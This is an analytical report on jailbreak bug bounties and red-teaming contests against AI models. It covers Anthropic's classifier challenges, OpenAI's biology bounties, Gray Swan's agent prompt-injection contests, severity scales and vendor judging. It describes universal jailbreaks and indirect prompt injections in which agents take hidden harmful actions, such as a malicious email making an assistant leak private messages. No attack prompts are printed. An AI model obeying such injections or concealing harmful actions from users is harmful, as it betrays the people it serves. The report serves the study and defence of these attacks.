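One report at first seemed to succeed on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the classifiers and did not count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. A few months later, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) stated that the company recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that rule, the first test arguably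 produced one universal jailbreak.

### How the rules of the test affect the result

To grade answers, Anthropic first asked a model without safeguards each question and made a checklist of the details that came up repeatedly in its answers. A language model then counted how many of those details appeared in a participant's answer. The participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the model without safeguards did on average.

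At this threshold, nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

The definition of "universal" matters even more. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but a report had to pass all ten questions to count as a full success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, defines it as one that works on a majority of the questions. If answering a majority of the questions at half the detail had been enough, the first test would have produced at least nine universal jailbreaks instead of none.

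The choice and number of questions also affect the result. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a list without the hardest questions would have been easier to complete. A longer list is harder to complete. If a method has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has a 17% chance of passing all eight questions on a list of eight and an 11% chance of passing all ten on a list of ten.

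Sharma and colleagues found that many of the answers that scored highest on the checklist contained the right details but would have been much less useful to an attacker than the unguarded model's answers. The partial successes therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help participants obtained.

### What no success among 183 people can show

Suppose each participant independently had the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all 183 would fail is then (1 − p)^183. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on p.

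The test is therefore strong evidence against a jailbreak that one participant in ten could find, because at least one of the 183 participants would almost certainly have found it. It is much weaker evidence against a jailbreak that is harder to find. If each participant had a 0.5% chance of success, all 183 would fail about 40% of the time, yet about 50 of 10,000 equally able attackers would be expected to succeed.

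Participants ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters. If only 20 of them had the necessary skills, the upper bound on a skilled person's chance of success would be about 14%, and higher still if those 20 had all tried similar methods.

Many participants in Anthropic's first test also seem to have stopped early. The best estimate is that the average participant worked for about 26 hours, and nobody succeeded in Anthropic's next test in less than an estimated 33 hours. Some participants in the first test may have worked far longer than average, but the typical one probably worked for less than 33 hours.

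Pay is another guide to the strength of the test. One full award of $15,000 spread over 3,000 hours would be $5 an hour, or about $3 an hour using the best estimate of the time spent. That is a poor return for anyone who expected to do no better than average. Partial awards raised the actual average to about $20 an hour, still low for skilled security work. The test must have relied heavily on people who were unusually confident or who wanted something besides money, such as experience or a reputation. Such people can be very good, but experts with well-paid alternatives had little reason to take part for the prize alone.

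### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers that blocked information about chemical weapons. Participants had to pass eight questions. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count includes only people who passed the first question, so more people probably tried.

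Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two, and they shared $55,000:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, were the first to pass every question with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, which earned $20,000.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight questions by any means, which earned $10,000.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed all eight with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered on the border of universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions.
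- Andres Aldana also passed all eight, but without a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had not promised the last two any payment but later decided to pay them as well. Depending on what it counted as a success, it could have reported one, two or four.

The four winners needed 50 hours on average. After passing seven questions, each needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth. The sixth question took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. A jailbreak that works on most of the questions may therefore still need much more work before it works on the rest.

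The pass mark varied by question, from 42% of an unguarded model's average score on the sixth to 91% on the second. The grader also made mistakes, and it refused to grade about 10% of submissions for the fourth question. These errors probably had little effect on the outcome. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions, and most people whose submissions the grader refused tried again.

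The $55,000 in prize money comes to about $15 for each hour participants worked. The winners worked roughly 200 of those hours in total, so they earned about $275 an hour, and the other participants earned nothing.

### Why the first system held and the second did not

Luck may partly explain the different results. The first test produced no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours, and the demonstration produced one in 3,700. If each hour of work was equally likely to succeed in either test, a single success had a 44% chance of coming in the demonstration. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the four entrants who passed every question, because the same assumption gives only about a 4% chance that all four would come in the demonstration.

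The systems were also different. The prototype in the first test would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A classifier that strict would stop many attacks, but no company could sell a product that used it. By the time of the demonstration, Anthropic had developed an updated version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. If the demonstration used similar settings, its classifier probably gave up some protection to let more ordinary questions through.

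Participants in the demonstration also got far more feedback. They could use the automatic grader repeatedly, whereas in most of the first test participants could resubmit a report only once after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker would have no grader and would have to test the instructions by following them, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated suspicious users and blocked their methods.

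The participants and rewards also changed. Anthropic selected the participants in the first test but let anyone join the demonstration. The first test paid for partial success, so a participant could collect an award and stop. The demonstration offered no money until February 5, when Anthropic announced prizes for passing all eight questions, which gave someone who had passed seven a strong reason to continue. Because Anthropic changed all these things at once, the results can't show how much each one mattered, but the extra feedback seems especially important given how many attempts the sixth question took.

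### Later rounds and the next generation of classifiers

Anthropic used the reports from the first test to improve its defences. It had a language model write variations on the attacks from the first half of the test and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, although releasing a new classifier can take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

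In May 2025 Anthropic ran a bounty on the classifiers it was preparing for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the bounty and other testing revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that the company had found remedies for them. The report does not give the number or separate the bounty's findings from those of the other testing.

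Cunningham and colleagues give much fuller results for four versions of the classifiers. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeds on more than five of eight questions, with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In the table, "universal" means an attack succeeded on all eight.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
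|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The previous system checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. An exchange classifier checks them together, which makes disguised content easier to recognise but took 50% more compute. To reduce this, the two-stage system screens everything with a small classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production version, the first check uses the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute. In a month of trials on real traffic, the production system flagged 0.05% of queries.

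The savings are clearer than the gain in security. If the production system had been as weak as the last generation, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence, because at the last generation's rate testers would have had about a 32% chance of finding none. The production system may well be the strongest of the four, but these counts are too small to establish that.

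For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks, and gave participants sample questions with their checklists. These changes should have helped people find more jailbreaks, which makes the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones may have been harder.

Another weakness of a rate per query is that queries vary in quality, so someone who sends thousands of careless attempts makes the system look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since these people might have joined to use the model for other purposes. This was sensible, but it doesn't separate skilled attempts from careless ones.

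### What OpenAI has published about its biology bounties

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any of its biology bounties. The first, a ten-question challenge for ChatGPT agent, opened in July 2025 (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025), and rounds on GPT-5 and later models followed. Outsiders don't know how many people took part, how long they worked, or whether anyone won. Participants in the GPT-5.5 round could not publish their own results because a non-disclosure agreement covered all findings.

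It is hard to tell from the rule changes whether anyone had won. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the list to five questions (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). This would raise the chance of answering every question from 11% to 33% for a method with an 80% chance on each. OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000. It might have made these changes because nobody had won, or because someone had and it wanted more reports.

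OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this used more than 700,000 A100 hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. Hours of computing are not comparable to hours of human work, but at this scale a bounty is only one part of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks.

### Does an unclaimed bounty show that a model is safe?

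A public prize gives many people a reason to look for a jailbreak, including people the company would never have thought to hire, so if an easy one existed, somebody would probably report it quickly. Anthropic's bounties provide some support for this argument. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in its last-generation system, so the program evidently attracted people who could find such flaws and were willing to report them. Their failure to beat the two-stage and production systems is therefore more informative than a lack of reports from a program that had never paid for a universal jailbreak.

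An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that no universal jailbreak exists when someone would probably have claimed the prize if one did. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If there is a 90% chance that someone would find it and claim the prize, an unclaimed prize lowers the company's estimate to 9%. But a capable person has to enter, find the jailbreak and choose to report it. If each of these steps has a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance of a claim is only 34%, and an unclaimed prize lowers the estimate only to 40%.

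The results for the two-stage system show that people who can break a system might not enter its bounty. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, and the top prize went unclaimed. But Cunningham and colleagues note that expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Someone who finds a jailbreak may also have a better use for it than claiming the bounty. In May 2025, Anthropic defended its top reward of $26,000 by calculating that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. This assumes that the person succeeds. In the public demonstration, participants took a combined 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak. At that rate, $26,000 is about $7 an hour, which is closer to what an average entrant could expect.

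Someone who has found a jailbreak can compare the reward with what a private buyer would pay. Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty may become less effective if universal jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere. It planned to monitor black markets and the number of active testers, and to consider raising rewards if necessary. It considers a damaging private sale unlikely, because the jailbreak would have to stay secret from everyone who might report it, and the buyer would risk detection. But if such a sale happened, the bounty would go unclaimed, just as it would if no jailbreak existed.

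## Results of prize competitions across many models

The developers' own challenges each tested one company's defences. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs public competitions in which entrants attack models from many developers for shares of a fixed prize pool. These contests have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks for a few dollars each. They have also been used to rank models, but the rankings are much less reliable than one might expect from the large number of attempts.

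### The contests so far

Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, offered $40,000. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) invited people to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. There were 25 models, according to Croft's *Gray Swan AI*, an entrant's account.

Two later contests, both aimed at AI agents, have published full results. In the first, held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, entrants tried to make agents break their operators' rules in 44 simulated situations, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records (Zou, Lin and colleagues, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). The second, held late in 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents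 to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, all models together | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Success rate, strongest to weakest model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
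| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Entrants broke every model in both contests. The costs per success include only prize money, not the cost of Gray Swan's staff or the computing needed to run the agents.

In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week through November 2. The prize pool is larger than the two earlier pools combined. Reflection AI entered its open-weight model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published that November, describes the contest as still under way and gives no results. Gray Swan does not appear to have published any by early December.

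### What the payout rules reward

Gray Swan's rules for its spring 2025 contest, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided the money among five kinds of prize. A "break" is a successful attack, and a "wave" is a set of new situations released about once a week.

| Prize | Total | How entrants won it |
|---|---|---|
| Total breaks | $86,000 | Ranking high by number of breaks, with ties going to the faster entrant |
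| Quantity | $45,000 | Taking a share of a pool divided equally among breaks |
| First break | $25,800 | Being first to break a model in every situation of a wave ($300 each time) |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Being among the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused ($500 each) |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Being among the first 50 new users to score a break ($100 each) |

The first two prizes, about three-quarters of the money, rewarded the number of breaks. An entrant earned credit only once for each pairing of a model and a situation, but a method that worked on all 22 models could earn 22 breaks in a single situation. The rules therefore encouraged entrants to try their methods widely and gave them little reason to look for new ones.

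The quantity prize also paid less per break as more people succeeded. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks would share $15,000, or $5 each. The competition had three such pools and about 62,000 breaks, an average of more than 20,000 per pool, but the rules counted only the first 15,000. If that limit applied to each pool separately, each counted break in a full pool earned $1 and any later break earned nothing.

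Among the top entrants, winnings depended mostly on speed. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the five leading entrants had 924 breaks each. That equals 21 models times 44 situations, so they had probably broken almost everything on offer and differed only in speed. The fourth-place entrant won $9,262 in total and the fifth-place entrant $3,659. Prizes for over-refusals and newcomers can account for at most $600 of that gap, so about $5,000 of it must have come from breaking models earlier.

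The sponsors seem to have gained little from rewarding speed. They wanted attacks to study after the contest, so it hardly mattered to them whether an attack came a few hours earlier or later. The rule favoured people who were free on Saturdays at 1 p.m. Eastern time, when each wave opened. The first-break prize was also $300 for every model, although attacks on the weakest model succeeded more than four times as often as attacks on the strongest. It did give people a reason to try the harder models once someone had claimed the prizes for the easier ones.

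Other contests have used different rules. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, broke ties first by success rate and only then by speed, which discourages careless attempts. Gray Swan's *def con 33*, a small contest linked to the DEF CON security conference, offered four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel of judges. This rewards originality directly, but entrants can't know in advance what the judges will like.

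In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of defences, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a side contest that rewarded short prompts. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Each success also earned 5,000 points minus the prompt's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The seven people with the highest scores shared another $14,600.

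This arrangement kept each challenge open after the first success, whereas a bounty paid only to the first finder gives everyone else a reason to stop. Shorter prompts may also make it easier for a developer to see which part of an attack matters. But a short attack is no more harmful than a long one, so entrants may have spent time trimming prompts when they could have been looking for other flaws. Cutting a prompt from 100 tokens to 50 raised its score by only 1%, so the $200 was probably the main reason to shorten it.

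### More successes or more copies

Paying by volume can lead to weaker defences if many of the successful attacks are near-copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a test of two automated attack tools. One collected 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained the model on each collection, then attacked both versions with methods new to the models. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons.

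According to the researchers, a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so a bigger collection can contain more copies of the same trick without covering more weaknesses. The test covered only forty tasks, and the researchers had chosen ones already known to be weak spots. People may also repeat a trick less than tools do because they get bored, but an entrant paid for each break has the same reason to reuse one.

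Some entrants in the late 2025 contest evidently reused the same attack with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one person, covering 21 situations and nine models. These remained in the data because they had removed only exact duplicates. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer distinct weaknesses, and finding each new one cost well over the average of $4.63 per success.

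Zorz describes researchers who gave their attack tool an extra reward whenever it succeeded with a technique it had not used before. A contest could offer people a similar bonus, though someone would have to decide which techniques count as new.

### Who earned the money

In the spring 2025 contest, 161 people, about 8% of those who took part, won an average of $1,067 each. The other 92% got nothing, so hardly anyone earned the overall average of $86. The top ten won $53,712 in total, which was 31% of the money for about 14% of the breaks. They earned $6 per break, compared with about $2.20 for everyone else.

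Success was even more concentrated in the late 2025 contest, where the 50 most active people, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. Dziemian and colleagues do not report how the prizes were divided. If the money had been divided in proportion to successes, those 50 would have received about $700 each on average, and the other 414 less than $12 each.

The pay was probably poor for most serious participants. Participants in the spring contest averaged about 900 attempts. If each attempt took one minute, the average participant worked 15 hours for $86, or less than $6 an hour. Some presumably took part for reasons other than money. The top ten were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and was the contest's main sponsor. Between contests, Gray Swan's *proving ground* offers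 weekly challenges for points and recognition.

### Anonymous models, automatic judges and appeals

Gray Swan hid the models' names so that entrants could not favour or target a particular company. In spring 2025 it warned that anyone who tried to identify a model might be disqualified. In the later contest it gave each participant a different set of false names and listed the models alphabetically by those names. This made it effectively random which model appeared first, where entrants who put in little effort would try it most.

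AI judges gave immediate verdicts in the spring contest, and entrants could appeal to human experts. The UK institute helped calibrate the AI judges and reviewed all the appeals. Its US counterpart, since renamed CAISI, joined as a co-judge on April 2 (Gray Swan announcement, 2025), four days before the contest ended.

In most situations in the late 2025 contest, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack, and every score had to be above 7. The first test leaves little room for argument, but the second depends on a threshold that Gray Swan took from earlier contests and did not check against the new data.

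Automatic judging can also fail in ways that only a person notices. Nasr and colleagues used a fully automatic system but found cases where it failed and brought in human judges for appeals.

Government judges are more credible than judges from a competing developer because they have no model to sell. But developers still had some influence over the contests. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 contest, commented on its design and helped to pay for earlier ones, and attacks succeeded least often against its Claude Opus 4.5 out of all 13 models. Hidden model names and a programmed check make favouritism in the judging unlikely. They do less to prevent a contest from using situations that happen to suit one company's training, although several other developers and both governments also advised on the design.

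### Why success rates do not rank models cleanly

An attack success rate depends on the attackers' skill as well as the model's robustness. Suppose experts succeed in 10% of their attempts on either of two models, and beginners in 1%. If experts make half the attempts on the first model but only a tenth of those on the second, and beginners make the rest, the overall success rates are 5.5% and 1.9%. The second model looks almost three times as safe as the first, although the two are equally robust.

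The side contest run by Nasr and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. In one part, people attacked six model versions with and without a filter meant to detect prompt injections. The success rate was higher with the filter for five of the six, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on one. A filter that only blocks attacks can hardly make a model that much easier to attack, so the most likely explanation is that different people made the attempts, or that the same people had improved with practice.

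Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end of the spring 2025 contest, when entrants already had methods that worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate of 2.5%. That rate is based on about 14,000 attempts, while most models received more than 70,000.

The mix of tasks also affects a model's overall attack success rate. In the late 2025 contest, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it was operating a computer visually and 8.9% when it was using other tools. Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they could not be tested on the visual tasks, which did most to raise Gemini's rate.

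Entrants in that contest could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attacks but only 3.2% of all attempts. Success rates from contests that count attempts differently are therefore not comparable.

Dziemian and colleagues defend the broad ordering by noting that between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and that a model's success rate showed no clear relation to how many people attacked it. These points are reasonable, but the number of attackers does not measure their skill or effort.

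The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which every model faced the same set of up to 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks working against it. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had originally been the weakest by a wide margin, was 45%, better than two other models. The set still favoured Opus, because it included 344 attacks that had originally worked against Gemini and only 44 that had worked against Opus.

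Large gaps between models are probably real, but small ones are too unreliable to interpret. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.47% with extended reasoning switched on and 1.61% without it. With more than 100,000 attempts on each version, that difference would be significant under a standard statistical test. But the test assumes that attempts are independent, and thousands of similar attempts by a few people are far from independent.

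None of these rates measures how often attacks succeed in real life. Entrants in the late 2025 contest could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any extra filters around their models. But even a success rate of 0.5% is dangerous if an attacker can try many agents.

### Where the attacks go

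The sponsors paid mainly for the data. After the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave the developers that had co-sponsored it the full set of attacks. After the late 2025 contest, it gave each participating developer only the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight models, while the UK and US institutes received everything. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirms that CAISI helped analyse the results.

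Gray Swan published 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and none had worked on a closed model. Gray Swan also released the software for running the tests, but not the other attacks, and offered to run the full set on request.

This division protects users but withholds the most useful information from the developers. The 44 attacks in the test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so every other developer would have learned a lot from them. Under the sharing rules, only Anthropic and the two governments received them. All the developers received the attacks on open-weight models, but these were less revealing, since none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. Gray Swan is cautious because an attack that works on a dozen models is the most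 dangerous kind to publish.

Seven of the 22 models in the spring 2025 contest also remained anonymous at their developers' request. Their attack success rates ranged from 3.0% to 4.6%, in the middle of the table. Some models in the contest were unreleased at the time, which may be why the developers wanted secrecy, but customers can't look up the results for the anonymous models.

Participants in the spring contest had to keep their own attacks private until 30 days after it ended. *Machine in the middle*, Gray Swan's rules for another contest, sets the same delay. This delay is much less restrictive than the non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's biology bounty.

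### A smaller pool of skilled entrants

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In the 2024 contest, entrants broke some models within minutes, and clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Developers have since made their models more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill because it requires setting up a realistic environment as well as writing a persuasive message.

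About 15,000 people had joined Gray Swan's Discord channel. Fredrikson said the number had not fallen, but would have without a lot of work by the company. Channel membership is a poor measure of how many people can break a current model, so that group could be shrinking even if the total is stable.

The published contests neither confirm nor contradict this account. The number of participants fell from nearly 2,000 in spring 2025 to 464 late that year, but the prize pool shrank by almost the same proportion, so prize money per participant stayed at $86. The success rate per attempt was also nearly the same, although the tasks were different. Turnout and results from the $300,000 contest would be more informative, because low turnout for the largest prize pool so far would be hard to attribute to too little prize money.

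Fredrikson also has a commercial reason to describe skilled testers as scarce, because Gray Swan sells access to them, including through private contests for developers. But the company seems to believe the claim, since its redesigned platform offers beginners' challenges between the main contests, training certificates, and a route into paid testing for the best performers. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

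If the pool of skilled attackers is shrinking, prizes for volume will become a worse use of money. Fifty people already produce 88% of the successes, so a sponsor loses much more when one of them leaves than it gains from dozens of newcomers. Most of the spring 2025 money was paid by ranking or as a share of a pot, so when those experts decided whether to enter, they could not predict what they would earn.

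## Who decides whether a report is valid, and what it is worth

In most bounty programs, the company whose model has the flaw decides whether a report counts, how serious the flaw is and what to pay. Rejecting a report can save the company far more than the bounty, since accepting it may mean having to delay a release, retrain a model or admit that its safeguards failed. Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not have sole authority to recognise an issue, especially when nobody else can verify that the issue exists.

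Companies also have reasons to judge fairly, because a long-running bounty depends on the same researchers coming back. In a made-up example, a company saves $5,000 by wrongly rejecting a report, and the researcher leaves. The researcher would have brought it three more reports, each worth $4,000 more to the company than its payout, so the company loses $12,000 to save $5,000. A reputation for unfairness could be expensive, because other companies compete for skilled researchers and a small group finds much of what security bounties pay for.

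This protects some people better than others. Someone who reports a single flaw has no future reports to withhold. Even a regular researcher may not know that a decision was wrong, because outsiders usually can't check a company's figures. A company may also be willing to lose a good researcher if accepting their report would delay an important launch.

Researchers can sometimes ask a bounty platform to step in. HackerOne offers mediation and Bugcrowd has an appeals process. Cattell and colleagues cite both as precedents for AI. But the companies pay the platforms, so the platforms have a reason not to press them too hard.

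### How companies score severity

A published scale limits a company's discretion because researchers can check its decisions against the scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual formula in conventional security, is hard to apply to AI safety. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* lists three difficulties: the product in which a company uses the model, the business and regulatory setting, and the difference between an elegant bypass and a severe outcome.

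Some developers have written their own scales. In November 2024, Microsoft rated a prompt injection as critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim had to click something, the rating dropped one level to "important". If the attack only changed what the model wrote, Microsoft treated it as a content issue and assessed it separately. The rating for stolen information depended on how confidential it was, so copying a secret model through its answers was critical and copying a public one was low. Microsoft also considered how easy a flaw was to exploit, and reserved the right to rate anything its scale didn't cover.

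Before Google opened its separate AI program in October 2025, it based rewards for AI flaws on impact and probability. Impact meant the harm an attack could do and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to notice.

| | High probability | Medium probability | Low probability |
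|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium impact | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low impact | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

A hypothetical report shows how much these scales leave to the reviewer's judgment. A researcher finds that a malicious email can make an office assistant send one of the victim's private messages to the attacker. The attack works only when the victim asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

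Under Microsoft's table, the reviewer would have to decide whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. The victim used the product as intended and clicked on nothing suspicious, which suggests a critical rating, but did have to do something, which suggests "important". The table also sets no minimum success rate for a critical rating, so the reviewer would have to decide how much the seven failures matter.

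Under Google's grid, the same report could earn very different sums. If the reviewer rated the impact as high, the reward would be up to $13,337 for a high probability and $1,337 for a low one. A generous reviewer might rate the probability as high because people summarise their inboxes every day and an attacker can send thousands of emails, while a strict one might rate it as low because of the failures. If the strict reviewer also rated the impact of one leaked message as medium, the reward would fall to between $100 and $500. Google's panel could then pay more for an unusually clever finding, pay less if the attack needed unusual user interaction, or combine closely related reports into one reward.

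Google's newer AI program sets rewards by type of attack and product, which leaves less room for argument about probability. It pays up to $15,000 for an attack that leaks sensitive data from a flagship product and up to $20,000 for one that changes a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek. The imagined attack arguably does both, since it leaks a message and sends an email from the victim's account. Google says a single panel will now review all rewards and pay the highest amount possible under its abuse and security tables, which should settle some overlaps in the researcher's favour.

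Even an honest reviewer can wrongly reject this report. If the attack works 30% of the time and the reviewer tries it three times, it has a 34% chance of failing every time. The reviewer might then close the report as impossible to reproduce.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores four things:

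- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could obtain it.

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the sum understates the risk, but they can't lower it. This protects researchers better than Google's rules, which let the panel adjust a reward in either direction. But Anthropic would still do the initial scoring of reports about its own models.

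The scale measures risk, and using it to set payments could be unfair to researchers. It compares a jailbroken model with the tools available when the reviewer assesses it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would score zero, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. A company that took months to review a report could therefore give it a lower rating because other models had gained the same ability in the meantime.

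The scale also gives the highest score for ease of discovery to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but using it to set payments would penalise researchers for finding something rare and keeping it confidential.

### The OLMo exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how a vendor judged reports about its model. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To make that intent clear, they wrote a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately included unachievable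 claims. A report had to show that the problem was important, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the model card.

Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, but the payments allow a rough estimate. They describe awards of $50 and $500, with at least two of the $500 awards going to one participant, and a single bonus of $1,000. If there were no other kinds of award, the $6,400 left after the bonus paid for between 20 and 110 awards, depending on how many were for $500.

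The judges came from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, which worked with it on OLMo's safety program. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to mediate disputes at the event, but in the published account, volunteers took the participants' point of view and helped them discuss their reports with the vendor's panel. The exercise therefore tested judging by the vendor, with advocates for the participants, and provides little evidence about independent judging.

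Reviewers struggled most with the difference between a single failure and a systematic flaw. Many participants submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer, as they might in a security program. The panel usually sent such reports back, because one failure could be a fluke. It then introduced the $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a general problem. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying the small award for jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

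One security engineer experienced all of these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his first examples. He then benefited from the $50 awards, but was frustrated again when his jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several discussions with the panel, he produced more systematic evidence and won the larger awards, plus the bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

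The panel changed the rules while participants were working, which is one of the things researchers fear when a company judges its own bounty. This worked tolerably well because the judges were in the same room and explained their decisions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the event would have failed without that much attention to participants, which an online program with thousands of reports could not give everyone.

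Reviewers also had trouble deciding what counted as harmful. The answer sometimes depended on why a user wanted the information, or on a country's laws and customs. Judging some reports required specialist knowledge, for example to tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

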